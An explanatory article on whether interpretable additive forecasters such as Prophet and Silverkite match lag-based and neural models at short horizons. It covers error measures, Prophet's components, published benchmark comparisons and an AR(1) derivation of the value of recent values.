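# When interpretable additive-regression forecasters remain competitive with neural models on short-horizon time series

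## Additive forecasters, short horizons and how accuracy is measured

An additive-regression forecaster is a statistical model that predicts a quantity over time as a sum of separate parts, such as a trend, a weekly or yearly cycle, the effect of holidays, and sometimes the effect of weather or price. Regression estimates the parts from past data, and a person can inspect each one separately. The best-known example is Prophet, which two researchers at Facebook described in 2017. NeuralProphet, LinkedIn's Silverkite and many electricity demand models belong to the same family.

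Neural forecasters can represent patterns that an additive model's sum of simple parts cannot, but they are harder to interpret and usually take more computation to train. Whether the additive model is less accurate, and by how much, depends on the data, the forecast horizon and the error measure.

### Series, origin and horizon

A time series is a set of measurements in time order. For example, a bakery might record how many cakes it sells each day. On Monday evening the owner knows sales through Monday and wants to forecast sales for the days ahead. Monday is the forecast origin, the last moment whose data the forecaster may use. The horizon, written h, is the number of steps from the origin to the day being forecast, so h = 1 is Tuesday and h = 7 is the following Monday. The length of a step matters because seven steps cover a week of daily data but only seven hours of hourly data.

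A short horizon runs from one step to about one cycle of the fastest seasonality, the shortest pattern that repeats. For the bakery's sales, which repeat weekly, that is up to 7 days. For hourly electricity use, which repeats daily, it is up to 24 hours.

The distinction between short and long horizons matters because the information useful for forecasting changes with the horizon. If Monday's sales were unusually high because a competitor had shut, Tuesday's will probably be high too. For a date more than a year away, Monday's sales are almost no help, and a forecast has to rely mostly on the trend and the time of year. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) compare one-step and 400-step forecasts in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*. They explain that the link between neighbouring values may dominate at one step but be irrelevant at 400, and that the inputs and methods that work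 well can also differ. A model's accuracy at one horizon is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy at another.

### The additive form

Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, the paper that introduced Prophet, write the model as

y(t) = trend(t) + seasonality(t) + holidays(t) + error(t)

where y(t) is the value on day t. Say the bakery's trend stands at 12 cakes a day, Saturdays add 6, and the day before Mother's Day adds 9. That day is a Saturday, so the forecast is 12 + 6 + 9 = 27 cakes. The error term is whatever the other parts leave over. The model treats it as random noise around zero, so it contributes nothing to the forecast.

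The additive form comes from two older ideas. Time-series decomposition splits a recorded series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and an irregular remainder; statistical offices use it to produce seasonally adjusted figures. Decomposition describes the past, but a forecaster also needs rules for extending each part to future dates. Generalized additive models (GAMs), which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the 1980s, supply such rules. A GAM predicts y as b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where b is a constant, each x is an input and each f is a curve whose shape is estimated from the data. Taylor and Letham describe Prophet as similar to a GAM in which time is the only input and the components are different functions of it. Without further inputs, Prophet is a calendar-only model that predicts from dates and has no term for recent values such as last week's sales.

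An additive model suits a bakery that sells 6 more cakes than the trend on Saturdays, even as the business grows. If Saturday sales are instead 50% above the trend at any size of business, the model should multiply the trend by a Saturday factor. The usual way to do this is to model the logarithm of sales, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities.

For these models, "interpretable" means that a person can plot each component, question it and change it. The bakery's owner might look at the weekly curve, find Wednesdays oddly low, remember that the shop closed on Wednesdays for half of last year, and remove those days from the data. In Prophet an analyst can also list the holidays that matter, mark a product launch as a date when the trend may change, or make the whole trend more or less flexible with a single setting. Taylor and Letham contrast this with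 automated software for ARIMA, a classical method. Its first settings are the maximum orders of the differencing, autoregressive and moving-average parts, and someone who knows the business but not the statistics wouldn't know how to adjust them. In 2017 it was still an open question whether an analyst's adjustments also make Prophet's forecasts more accurate, and the paper offered only anecdotal evidence.

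Taylor and Letham call their approach "a curve-fitting exercise" and acknowledge the drawback that it does not explicitly represent how each value depends on earlier ones, as some other models do. They also had long horizons in mind, typically 30, 90, 180 or 365 days in their work at Facebook. Fitting a curve to calendar patterns is sensible at those horizons. Prophet was not designed for forecasts a day or a week ahead, so poor results there do not show that it fails at its intended task.

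### The rivals

The simplest competitor is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier, so it predicts that next Saturday's sales will equal last Saturday's. The plain naive forecast repeats the latest value. Neither has anything to estimate, and if a model cannot beat them, its complexity has not improved the forecast. Yet they can be hard to beat. In a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a purely random change, the plain naive forecast is the best possible in theory. Hewamalage and colleagues name stock prices, wind speed and wind power as series that are close to random walks.

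Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the series' level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

with α between 0 and 1. A high α makes the forecast follow recent sales closely, and a low one makes it slow to react. Fuller versions keep running estimates of the trend and the seasonal pattern too. ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, predicts a series from its own recent values, called lags, and from its own recent forecast errors. Often it first replaces the values with their changes from one step to the next (the "differencing" above), which removes a drifting level. Both methods respond directly to the last few observations, which a calendar-only model does not.

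A recurrent neural network processes a series one step at a time and maintains an internal state, a set of numbers that summarises the series so far. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates, small learned functions that control how much of the state is kept at each step. A transformer processes a stretch of history all at once and computes how much weight each point should get in interpreting the others. Both kinds of network have many parameters, so forecasters often train one global model on many series. Prophet, exponential smoothing and ARIMA are normally local, with a separate model for each series. The new Python edition of the introductory textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, which the International Institute of Forecasters (2025) announced in April 2025, adds a chapter on neural networks, including recurrent ones.

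Pretrained forecasters are large models that a developer trains on many series in advance, so that a user can apply them to a new series without any fitting. *Time Series Forecasting Using Foundation Models* (Peixeiro, 2025) covers TimeGPT, Lag-Llama and Chronos, among others, and notes that most of the models in the book use the transformer design. A chapter summary from the publisher, Manning, lists the advantages as a quick start, less need for expertise and strong performance even on series with few data points. It lists the drawbacks as higher computing and storage needs, privacy questions when someone else hosts the model, and the chance that a custom model does better in a niche.

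### Measuring error

Suppose the bakery sold 10, 12, 11 and 13 cakes on the four days in its training data, the part of the record a model learns from. A model forecasts sales of 13 and 12 for the next two days, but the bakery sells 12 and 14. The errors, ignoring their signs, are 1 and 2, and there are four measures that summarise them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average the errors without their signs: (1 + 2) / 2 | 1.5 cakes |
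| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Square the errors, average them, take the square root: √((1 + 4) / 2) | 1.58 cakes |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | Divide each error by that day's sales, then average: (1/12 + 2/14) / 2 | 11.3% |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | Divide the MAE by the naive forecast's MAE on the training data: 1.5 / 1.67 | 0.90 |

RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does. In an example from the textbook chapter *Error measures*, ten forecasts are each off by exactly 1, so both measures equal 1. Changing a single actual value from 10 to 20 raises the MAE to 1.8 and the RMSE to 3. Forecasting the median of the possible outcomes minimises the expected MAE, while forecasting the mean minimises the expected RMSE. If a wedding cake sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily sales are zero, so always forecasting zero minimises the MAE but is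 no help to the baker. The difference between the measures can also bias comparisons between models. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that train the new method to minimise absolute error and its competitors to minimise squared error, then score them all by MAE.

MAPE is popular because percentages are easy to understand, and Taylor and Letham prefer it for that reason. It is undefined when the actual value is zero, as on a day without sales. It also favours forecasts that are too low, which *Error measures* illustrates with a die. The average roll is 3.5, but always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. If the die shows a one, a forecast of 3.5 has an error of 250%, whereas the error of a forecast that is too low cannot exceed 100% unless the forecast is negative.

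Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE to get round such problems. Its denominator comes from applying the one-step naive forecast to the training data. For the bakery, "same as yesterday" would have missed by 2, then 1, then 2, an average of 5/3, or 1.67 cakes. In general, for T training values,

MASE = MAE / [ (|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |y_T − y_(T−1)|) / (T − 1) ]

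Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) has no units, so one can average it over products that sell in tens and products that sell in thousands. It can also handle zeros, unless the training values are all identical. Hyndman and Koehler tried many measures on three real series containing zeros, negative numbers or runs of equal values, and only MASE was usable on all three.

The bakery model's MASE of 0.90 means that its average error was 10% smaller than the naive forecast's average error in the training data. The model was still less accurate than the naive forecast on the two test days. Repeating the last training value, 13, for both days would have missed by 1 each time, for an MAE of 1.0 and a MASE of 0.60.

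A competitive method can have a MASE above 1. The numerator may hold errors from forecasts made seven days ahead, while the denominator always comes from forecasting one day ahead, which is easier. *Error measures* cites MASE values for competitive methods of 1.38 on monthly data, 1.43 on quarterly data and 2.28 on yearly data. Some researchers base the denominator on the seasonal naive forecast instead, which also changes the scale. MASE is therefore much safer for ranking methods within a single test than for comparing figures from different papers.

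### What counts as competitive

An additive forecaster is competitive with a neural one if the difference in their errors is too small to distinguish from noise on a fair test, or too small to change the decision the forecast informs. A fair test gives both models the same information at the same forecast origins, scores them at the same horizon and includes a simple benchmark such as the seasonal naive forecast.

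Two days of cake sales are too few to separate a real difference from noise. With larger samples, statisticians can use formal tests such as the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average gap between two forecasts' errors with the gap that chance alone could produce. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, showed that MASE fits the assumptions behind this test, while various other measures do not. Hewamalage and colleagues say that when a test finds no significant difference, a user may reasonably choose between the methods on other grounds, such as simplicity or speed.

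Small tests favour the simple model because noise can hide a real difference in accuracy. A study of three series from a single origin may well find no significant difference between a good method and a mediocre one, so a tie is weak evidence that they are equally accurate. With thousands of series, however, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

A forecast should therefore also be judged by the decision it leads to. If the bakery bakes in trays of six, forecasts of 13 and 15 cakes both mean three trays, so the more accurate one gains the owner nothing. *Error measures* treats forecasts that lead to the same plan as equally good. Accuracy can be an even weaker guide to usefulness. Hewamalage and colleagues cite work by Spiliotis and others on retail sales data from the M5 forecasting competition, in which simpler methods could outperform sophisticated machine learning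 when judged by how well the stock was managed. But judging a forecast this way requires knowing the size of the tray and the cost of an unsold cake, which a table of forecast errors doesn't include.

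## Trend, seasonality and holidays: forecasting from the calendar alone

Because Prophet has no term for recent values, the bakery's forecast for next Saturday stays the same whether Friday's sales are 5 cakes or 50, unless the owner refits the model. Refitting on Friday night changes the forecast only slightly, because Friday is one day among hundreds. *Prophet*, by NHSX (a digital unit of England's National Health Service), calls the model "largely deterministic". How much accuracy the model loses by responding so little to recent sales depends on how much of the series the calendar explains and whether the pattern has changed recently.

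### The trend

Prophet's default trend is a chain of straight lines that meet end to end. It can bend at dates called changepoints, but it cannot jump. At time t its value is

g(t) = m + k·t + Σ δⱼ·(t − sⱼ)

where m is the starting level, k is the initial slope, and δⱼ is the change in slope at changepoint sⱼ. The sum covers only the changepoints before t. Suppose the bakery starts at 10 cakes a day and grows by 0.01 cakes a day, and the slope rises by 0.02 on day 200. On day 300 the trend is 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 cakes. Beyond the end of the data it continues at its latest slope, here 0.03 cakes a day, for as long as the forecast runs.

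The software spreads 25 possible changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the history unless an analyst enters changepoints by hand, according to *Automatic Forecasting Procedure*, the manual for the R version (Duong, Taylor and Letham, 2026).

The trend can change slope at 25 dates, so it could follow every short-lived fluctuation. To prevent this, Taylor and Letham give each δⱼ a prior, a probability distribution that specifies which values are plausible before fitting. They use a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|δⱼ|/τ). Because it has a sharp peak at zero, the fitted slope stays almost the same at most of these dates and changes noticeably at only a few. The default τ is 0.05. A larger τ makes the trend more flexible, and as τ approaches zero the trend becomes a single straight line.

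Prophet also offers an S-shaped logistic trend, C / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))), for quantities whose growth must level off, such as the number of Facebook users in a region. The analyst supplies the ceiling C, which may change over time.

### Weekly and yearly cycles

Prophet builds each seasonal cycle from Fourier terms, which are pairs of sine and cosine waves:

s(t) = Σ [aₙ·cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ·sin(2πnt/P)], for n = 1 to N

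P is the length of the cycle and N, the order, is the number of pairs. The nth pair completes n waves per cycle. Regression estimates the weights aₙ and bₙ. The yearly cycle has order 10, so it has 20 weights, and the weekly cycle has order 3, so it has 6. Each weight has a normal prior centred on zero, which favours smoother curves.

For daily data, the six weekly weights and the level of the trend make seven adjustable numbers, as many as there are days in the week, so the weekly component can take any shape. The yearly component is much more limited because its shortest wave lasts 36.5 days. It can follow a gradual summer rise but not a single busy day. The yearly curve has only 21 adjustable numbers (20 weights and the level) for 365 days. If the bakery sells 9 extra cakes on the same date every year, the curve rises on that date by only 9 × 21/365, or about half a cake.

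Data recorded at shorter intervals need higher Fourier orders. In *Advanced forecasting methods*, a chapter of their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos fit Prophet to half-hourly electricity demand. They use order 10 for the daily cycle (which allows waves as short as 2.4 hours), order 5 for the weekly cycle and order 3 for the yearly cycle.

### Holidays

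Prophet handles sharp or moving events separately. For each holiday, it creates an indicator column that is 1 on the holiday's dates and 0 on all others, and regression estimates one effect for that column. The analyst lists past and future dates or uses the built-in country calendars, which run from 1995 to 2045. This suits Thanksgiving, which falls on the fourth Thursday in November, and festivals that follow the lunar calendar. Days around a holiday can have their own effects. Holiday effects also have a normal prior.

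Sales records rarely contain many examples of each holiday. Four years of sales include four Mother's Days, and if daily sales vary at random by about 4 cakes, the estimated holiday effect will typically be off by about 2 cakes.

The additive form also causes trouble when a holiday's effect depends on the day of the week. Say the bakery closes on Christmas Day, and the trend is 12 cakes with 6 more on Saturdays. The Christmas effect should be −18 on a Saturday and −12 on an ordinary weekday. A single compromise of −15 gives a forecast of 3 cakes for a Saturday Christmas and −3 for a weekday one, and the owner would have to overwrite both with zero.

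### Fitting and intervals

Prophet estimates the trend, cycles and holidays together. Leaving aside a few weak priors, it looks for the parameter values that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² / 2σ² + T·ln σ + Σ|δ| / τ + Σβ² / 2b² + Σκ² / 2ν²

Here ŷ is the fitted value, σ is the typical size of the noise and T is the number of observations. The Fourier weights are β and the holiday effects are κ, with prior scales b and ν. The first two terms measure how well the model fits the data, and the other three penalise large parameters. The solution is called the maximum a posteriori estimate. Prophet finds it with L-BFGS, an algorithm that reduces the objective step by step, using its last few steps to estimate the objective's curvature.

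The default penalties fall mostly on the trend. Prophet first rescales the data so that the history has length 1 and the largest value is 1. On that scale, a slope change of 0.1 adds 0.1/0.05 = 2 to the penalty, while a Fourier weight of 0.1 adds 0.1²/(2 × 10²) = 0.00005. Taylor and Letham doubted that a typical history is long enough to choose these settings by testing many values on past data. They set defaults and left further adjustment to the analyst.

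| Part | Default in version 1.1.7 |
|---|---|
| Trend | 25 possible changepoints in the first 80% of the history; Laplace prior with scale 0.05 |
| Yearly cycle | Order 10; on if there are at least two years of data |
| Weekly cycle | Order 3; on if there are at least two weeks of data, less than a week apart |
| Holidays | None until the user adds them; normal prior with scale 10 |
| Interval | 80% wide, from 1,000 simulated futures |

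Prophet produces a forecast interval by simulating futures in which the slope of the trend keeps changing as often, and by as much on average, as it did in the past. If the history has S changepoints in T days, each future day has probability S/T of being a changepoint. The size of each new slope change is drawn from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the average absolute slope change in the history. Prophet then adds random noise to each simulated path.

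At short horizons, noise makes up most of the interval. With 25 changepoints in 700 days, only about 22% of simulated weeks contain any change in slope. The default interval treats the estimated seasonal pattern as exactly right. Including uncertainty about that pattern requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method that draws many plausible sets of parameters instead of finding one best set. Taylor and Letham did not expect the intervals to cover exactly the stated share of outcomes, because the trend may not change slope as often in the future as it did in the past.

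### A jump just before the forecast

This trend handles a recent change of level poorly. Suppose a daily series stays at 100 for 690 days and then at 110 for the last ten. The history is just short of two years, so Prophet leaves the yearly cycle off. The last possible changepoint is at day 560, so the trend from there to the forecast origin must be a single straight line, fitted to 130 days at 100 and ten days at 110. A least-squares fit ends between 102 and 103, and the prior pulls it slightly lower. If the series stays at 110, Prophet's forecasts for the next seven days are all too low by 7 or 8.

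The seasonal naive forecast recovers within a week. For the first few days after the jump, it repeats values of 100 from the week before, but after seven days at 110 it repeats only 110s. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.3 closes 30% of the remaining gap each day, so its level is 109.7 after ten days.

Prophet's 80% interval does not reflect the problem. It runs only from about 101 to 104, because the long flat stretch makes the estimated noise small. Refitting every day helps only slowly. Thirty days after the jump, the fitted line ends at about 107, and the jump does not fall within the first 80% of the history until about 170 days have passed.

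The user can allow later changepoints, but the default leaves enough data to project the trend and avoids overfitting fluctuations at the end of the series, according to Facebook's *Trend Changepoints*, a page of Prophet's documentation. If an analyst puts a changepoint exactly at the jump, least squares draws a line that climbs by about 1.4 a day, because the trend can bend but not jump. The line reaches 114 at the origin and 124 a week later, which is a worse forecast than 102. The prior would reduce the overshoot by an amount that depends on the noise.

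A better remedy is an extra input that is 0 before the jump and 1 afterwards. Regression gives it a weight of about 10, and the forecast becomes 110. But someone first has to notice the jump and judge that it will last.

### When the seasonal shape changes

Prophet fits one weekly shape and one yearly shape to the whole history, so a recent change in either pattern has little effect on the forecast when most of the data predates it. Suppose a bakery was closed for the first 100 Sundays on record and sold 10 cakes on each of the last four. Its average Sunday sales are about 0.4 cakes, and Prophet's weekly curve will forecast roughly that, while the seasonal naive forecast is 10. An analyst who knows about the new opening hours can define separate weekly patterns for the two periods.

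Prophet is harder to correct when a cycle has no fixed length. The number of lynx trapped in Canada each year rose and fell roughly every ten years, but not on a regular schedule. In *Facebook's Prophet uses Stan* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested this series as a test that Prophet would probably fail. A commenter then fitted default Prophet to the first 80 years and forecast the rest with an RMSE of 2,194, compared with 1,480 for a simple predator-prey model. The commenter had not added a ten-year cycle to Prophet. Doing so might have helped, but a cycle of fixed length would still drift out of step with the lynx numbers.

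Short histories also make the yearly cycle hard to estimate. With one year of data, a busy March may be a yearly pattern or a single good month, and the model has no second March to compare it with. In one of Taylor and Letham's examples, Prophet slightly overfitted the yearly cycle when it had only a year of data. The software now leaves the yearly cycle off by default until there are two years of data. That avoids an unreliable curve, but the forecast then has no yearly pattern, and a summer peak can appear as growth in the trend.

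### Measuring seasonal strength

Seasonal strength measures how much of a series' movement around its trend follows a repeating pattern. The documentation of the Python library wraquant credits the formula to Wang, Smith and Hyndman (2006):

strength = max(0, 1 − Var(R) / Var(S + R))

The strength of seasonality is 1 − Var(R)/Var(S + R), where S is the seasonal component, R is the remainder, and S + R is the series with the trend removed. An analyst first separates these components with STL, a method that uses repeated local smoothing. If the remainder has a variance of 4 and the detrended series has a variance of 20, the strength is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. The seasonal pattern accounts for almost all the movement around the trend when the strength is near 1, and almost none when it is near 0.

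The R function feat_stl() does the whole calculation. R4DS's *STL features*, a set of notes on Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, applies it to Australian tourism. Holiday trips to one region, apparently Alice Springs, have a yearly seasonal strength of 0.83, compared with 0.25 for business trips there.

The measure of seasonal strength is unreliable when the data cover few cycles. For example, if we estimate a seasonal pattern from two years of pure noise by averaging the two values for each date, the average absorbs half the variance, so the strength comes out at about 0.5 even though there is no pattern. The effect is small when there are many cycles.

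STL can also let the seasonal shape change gradually, which Prophet's fixed curves cannot do, so a high seasonal strength does not guarantee that Prophet will fit well. It also does not favour Prophet over other seasonal methods, since a strong weekly pattern helps the seasonal naive forecast too. The same R function reports the correlation between neighbouring remainders. If this correlation is high, recent values contain useful information that a calendar-only model leaves out.

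### Results on strongly seasonal series

Facebook launched Prophet with the post *Prophet forecasting at scale* (2017), which presented the software as a response to a shortage of people who could make good forecasts. A critique on Data Science Central quotes a 2017 Facebook post as claiming that Prophet's default settings often produce forecasts as good as those of skilled forecasters, and objects that the claim came without explicit benchmarks.

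Taylor and Letham tested Prophet on only one daily series, the number of events that people created on Facebook, which has weekly and yearly cycles and a sharp dip at the end of the year. They made forecasts from nine past dates, one per quarter after the first year, and plotted a smoothed MAPE for horizons of 30 to 180 days. Prophet with default settings had lower error at every horizon than automated ARIMA, automated exponential smoothing, the seasonal naive forecast and TBATS, which combines exponential smoothing with several Fourier cycles.

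Automated ARIMA captured no seasonality. Exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast captured the weekly cycle but not the yearly one. TBATS included both cycles, but like the others it overreacted to the dip at the end of the year. Prophet missed a recent change in trend at one of the three forecast origins that the paper illustrates.

A single series can show that Prophet's design works on the kind of data it was meant for, but not how often Prophet would beat other methods on other series. Taylor and Letham had also developed the model through repeated work on Facebook's data. The nine forecast dates provide less evidence than nine separate tests would, because the origins are a quarter apart and each forecast runs for 180 days. Neighbouring forecasts therefore share about half their test days, and the whole test covers only about five separate 180-day periods. The plotted horizons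 also start well beyond the first week.

*Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (Shapiro and Panvelwala, 2026) is a newer comparison with the same bias towards long horizons. It forecasts daily retail sales and Tesla's share price with Prophet, several versions of ARIMA, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The retail models were trained on data from 2013 to 2016 and forecast all of 2017 from a single origin. The Tesla models were trained on data from 2015 to 2023 and forecast 2024. Errors are on a logarithmic scale, where an RMSE of 0.12 corresponds to a typical error of about 13%.

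| Model | Cycles in the model | Retail RMSE | Tesla RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | Weekly and yearly | 0.1211 | 0.0980 |
| Random forest | Weekly and yearly, through its inputs | 0.2690 | 0.0751 |
| ARIMA, automatic | None | 0.2741 | 0.0642 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | Weekly | 0.3118 | Not tested |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | None | 0.3427 | 0.0641 |
| ARIMA(2,1,2) | None | 0.3503 | 0.0640 |

Prophet's lead on the retail data is large, but none of the ARIMA models had a term for the strong yearly cycle in that series. Far from the forecast origin, an ARIMA model without seasonal terms predicts a nearly flat or straight line. The seasonal version repeated a weekly pattern, but it also projected any recent rise or fall through the whole year. The comparison included no seasonal naive benchmark. An obvious one would repeat the sales from 364 days earlier, which keeps the weekdays aligned.

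The random forest had the information it needed, since its inputs included the month and the value from 365 days earlier, but its training was faulty. In the published code, the 7-day and 30-day averages for each training day include that day's sales, which the model has to predict. During the test the averages cover only earlier days, so the fitted trees depend on information missing from the test inputs. The forest also had to use its own forecasts as inputs for later days, which lets errors build up over the year.

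Shapiro and Panvelwala report that all the differences from Prophet are statistically significant on the Diebold–Mariano test (p < 0.01). They describe a correction for correlated errors, but the code sets the test's horizon to 1, which leaves the correction out. A forecast that is too low one week tends to be too low the next, so errors from a single year-long forecast are likely to be strongly correlated, and the p-values therefore overstate the evidence.

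They also measure the coverage of Prophet's retail intervals against the wrong target, reporting a shortfall from 95%. The code never changes Prophet's default interval width of 80%, so the actual coverage of 83.8% was close to its target.

### Results on less regular series

On Tesla's share price, Prophet had the highest error of all the models, about 50% above ARIMA's. If the price behaves like a random walk, the best forecast is the latest value. Forecasts from ARIMA models like these soon settle close to a constant, which probably explains why three versions have almost the same RMSE. Prophet instead extended its fitted slope for a year and added weekly and yearly patterns that there is little reason to expect in a share price.

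The data raise doubts about both comparisons. The Tesla series has 2,609 observations, as many as there were weekdays in the ten years, even though the stock exchange was closed on holidays. Shapiro and Panvelwala also list prices through December 31, 2024, but they accessed the data on December 15. Tesla's split-adjusted price stayed below $30 for the first half of the period, until the end of 2019, yet they report a 25th percentile of $88.04. The retail data contain fractional sales, with a minimum of 316.51 units. The series may not be the public data that the paper describes, so the exact results deserve little weight.

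Shapiro and Panvelwala advise against using Prophet for forecasts one step ahead or within a day, where they expect autoregressive models or exponential smoothing to do better. Their experiment did not test this advice, because it scored each year as a whole.

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos ran a milder test in *Advanced forecasting methods*, fitting three models to Australia's quarterly cement production from 1988 to 2007 and forecasting the next ten quarters. Prophet's seasonal cycle suited quarterly data. The errors are in thousands of tonnes, and the mean error is the actual value minus the forecast.

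| Model | RMSE | MAE | Mean error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 216 | 186 | −161 | 1.27 |
| Exponential smoothing | 222 | 191 | −171 | 1.30 |
| Prophet | 247 | 214 | −175 | 1.46 |

Prophet came last, with an RMSE 14% above ARIMA's. All three models forecast far too much cement for 2008 to 2010, by a margin much larger than the differences between them. Ten quarters from one origin are not enough to rank the models, but they show that Prophet can forecast a seasonal series less accurately than other models that include the same seasonality. (The software scales MASE by the seasonal naive forecast here.)

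According to the textbook, Prophet "rarely gives better forecast accuracy than alternative approaches". The blog post *Forecasting Benchmarks and Practice* quotes this and adds a test on about 3,000 monthly sales series from shops in malls. On average, ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a variant called complex exponential smoothing all had lower errors than Prophet. Prophet had the lowest MAE of the four on 10–12% of the series, compared with the roughly 25% expected if all four were equally good. The data are private and the post does not give the horizon. Monthly totals also hide the weekly cycle and most holiday effects, so the test is weak evidence about daily forecasts a week ahead.

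## Recent values: why models with lags win the first few steps

Suppose the calendar forecast for Monday is 12 cakes, but the bakery sells 20. A calendar-only model does not use those 8 extra sales when it forecasts Tuesday. For a simple kind of series, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate exactly how much error this adds.

### The cost of ignoring the last value

Let the series be a known calendar pattern plus a residual, so that y(t) = c(t) + r(t). The residual follows a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each residual is a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus new noise:

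r(t) = φ·r(t − 1) + e(t)

The noise e(t) has variance σ² and no pattern. On average, half of today's surplus carries over to tomorrow if φ is 0.5, and none does if φ is 0.

A calendar-only model forecasts c(t + h). Its error is the whole residual on that date, which has variance σ²/(1 − φ²) at every horizon. A model with lags adds the part of today's residual that should survive:

forecast = c(t + h) + φ^h·r(t)

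With φ = 0.5, Monday's surplus of 8 cakes raises Tuesday's forecast from 12 to 16 and Wednesday's from 12 to 14. It adds less than 0.1 to the forecast for the following Monday.

The remaining error comes only from noise that arrives after the forecast origin. Its variance is σ²(1 + φ² + … + φ^(2h−2)), which equals σ²(1 − φ^(2h))/(1 − φ²). Dividing this by the calendar-only variance and taking the square root gives

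RMSE with lags / RMSE without lags = √(1 − φ^(2h))

| φ | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 7 | h = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.997 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

At φ = 0.9, lags remove more than half of the error one step ahead and almost none of it 24 steps ahead. At φ = 0.3, they remove only 5% even at the first step. A calendar-only model is therefore competitive when its residuals are nearly uncorrelated, or when the horizon is long enough for their autocorrelation to fade. If a forecaster will accept an RMSE that lags could cut by 5%, the calendar-only model is accurate enough from about the second step at φ = 0.5 and from about the twelfth at φ = 0.9. At φ = 0.99, which is plausible for some hourly series, it isn't accurate enough until the horizon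 reaches nearly five days.

Many tests average the error over all steps up to the horizon, which makes lags look more useful than they are at the last step. With φ = 0.9, the RMSE ratio is 0.88 on the seventh day but 0.73 over the whole week.

Galbraith (1999), in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, studied the same decay in series without a calendar pattern, using the long-run mean as the benchmark. Galbraith defines a forecast's content as the proportion by which it reduces the benchmark's mean squared error. For an AR(1) process with known parameters, this is φ^(2h) at h steps ahead. The content horizon is the point beyond which the model no longer beats the mean. In data from Canada and the United States, it was about two quarters for economic growth, but 24 months for Canadian inflation and 40 months for American inflation. The content horizon can therefore differ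 widely between series, even within the same field.

### Checking the residuals

An analyst can estimate the cost without assuming an AR(1) process. Huang, in *ARMA Models*, a set of university lecture notes, derives the best linear forecast of a stationary series from its autocorrelations. (A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time.) If the forecast uses only the latest residual, the formula reduces to

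RMSE with the latest residual / RMSE without it = √(1 − ρ(h)²)

where ρ(h) is the correlation between residuals h steps apart. The analyst runs the calendar-only model on past dates, records its errors and computes this correlation at the horizon of interest. If ρ(1) is 0.6, the latest residual would cut the one-step RMSE by 20%. Further lags may cut it more.

It is better to measure the correlation using errors from dates outside the training data, because a flexible trend can follow fluctuations in its own training data, making the training residuals look less correlated than the errors in real forecasts. The size of the correlation matters more than its statistical significance. With 400 residuals, a correlation slightly above 0.1 is significant at the usual 5% level, but using it would improve the RMSE by only about 0.5%.

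In *Demand Forecasting for Platelet Usage* (2021), the calendar-only model passes this check. The paper compares Prophet with ARIMA on daily demand for platelets, a blood product, with both models trained on two years of data and refitted every day. Prophet's residuals showed no repeated autocorrelation pattern, and their standard deviation was 5.90, compared with 6.80 for ARIMA. Prophet directly modelled seasonality, which was a main feature of the demand. Lags could add little because little correlation remained in the residuals.

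The derivation assumes that both models have the correct calendar pattern and that the second has the correct φ. In practice, estimating extra parameters adds error, which can outweigh the benefit at long horizons. In Galbraith's simulations of a process with two lags, a model fitted to 100 observations had a mean squared error at 20 steps about 0.9% higher than that of the plain mean. With 400 observations the difference was 0.02%, so unnecessary lags add little error if there are few of them and the history is long.

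A more serious assumption is that the residual always returns to zero. It doesn't after a lasting jump in the level, like the one from 100 to 110 in the earlier example, so a calendar-only model does worse than the formula implies. The extreme case is a random walk, where φ = 1 and the residual has no fixed variance. The formula is for RMSE, but the ratio at each step is the same for MAE if the errors are normally distributed.

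### Lags inside an additive model

Silverkite, the main algorithm in LinkedIn's open-source forecasting library, includes recent values in the additive sum. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Greykite*, write the forecast as

growth + seasonality + holidays + autoregression + regressors + interactions

The autoregression part is a weighted sum of lags and averages of lags. Averages keep the number of weights small. A daily model with three weeks of separate lags needs 21 weights, while the average for the same weekday over the past three weeks needs one. By default, all the parts are estimated together with ridge regression, which penalises squared weights.

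The model stays additive because each lag contributes its weight times a past value, which an analyst can plot like any other component. The calendar components change meaning, however. In the AR(1) example, substituting y − c for the residual gives

y(t) = [c(t) − φ·c(t − 1)] + φ·y(t − 1) + e(t)

Suppose the bakery normally sells 18 cakes on Saturdays and 12 on every other day, and φ = 0.5. The calendar part in brackets is then 12 on Saturdays, 3 on Sundays and 6 on other days. Sunday's value is low because the lag term already contributes 9 cakes, half of Saturday's sales. Someone who looked only at the weekly curve would wrongly conclude that Sundays are slow.

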